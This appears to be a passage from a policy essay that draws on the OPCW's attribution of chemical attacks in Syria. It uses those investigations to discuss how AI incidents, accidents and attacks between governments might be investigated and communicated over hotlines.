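At first, the fact-finding mission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in Syria could establish whether somebody had used chemical weapons but not who. In 2015 the United Nations Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team with the power to identify culprits. On 4 April 2017 sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, said that Syrian aircraft had hit a rebel warehouse containing toxic substances, which would have made the release an accident. The investigators found that the gas had come from a crater in a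 road, probably made by a bomb dropped from the air. They also concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with a chemical from the stockpile Syria surrendered in 2013. In October 2017 the team held the Syrian government responsible.

Russia vetoed a Security Council extension of the team's mandate, which ended that November. The OPCW's members bypassed the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify culprits itself. Syria refused to let the new team into the country. The team worked from samples, witnesses and other records, and in January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Russia and Syria rejected the findings.

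The investigators therefore reached a finding despite the refusal, and a physical test contradicted the claim of accident. But they worked far too slowly to influence the first response. The United States struck a Syrian airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. American, British and French forces struck Syria a week after the Douma attack, before inspectors had reached the site. The findings had more effect in the long run. In April 2021, after an earlier report by the new team, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights.

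Investigating an AI incident would be harder in some respects. The OPCW had a sample of the suspect's stockpile to compare with the poison. In an AI case, the equivalent would be the operator's logs, which the operator can delete in seconds, whereas chemical traces can stay in the soil for weeks. If the model is published, though, investigators can download a copy and see whether it behaves like the agent in the attack. A match would still not identify the operator.

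### Accidents, attacks and cases that stay open

After an accident, a hotline can do more than investigators because it can deliver an explanation before ministers have committed themselves publicly. That depends on the operator telling its government quickly, so a domestic reporting law may matter more than the hotline. Investigators can then confirm the explanation over the following weeks, which would help a government that wants to stand down but needs evidence to show its critics.

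After a deliberate attack, the attacker can lie over the hotline, and the victim can use it to accuse the attacker privately. In October 2016 the Obama administration warned Moscow about election interference over a channel set up for cyber incidents. Neutral investigators cannot stop the attack or punish anyone, but their findings could persuade governments that distrust American intelligence. They would be most useful if the attacker falsely claimed the attack was an accident, provided some evidence survived outside the attacker's control.

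If the cause stays unknown, both governments can use a hotline to request records from each other without making each request a public accusation. Investigators can preserve what exists and publish a list of what is missing and who is withholding it, as the WHO's experts did for COVID-19. That work may be useful years later. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited the OPCW in, and its director general visited Damascus within two months, so inspectors could begin asking for records the old government had withheld.
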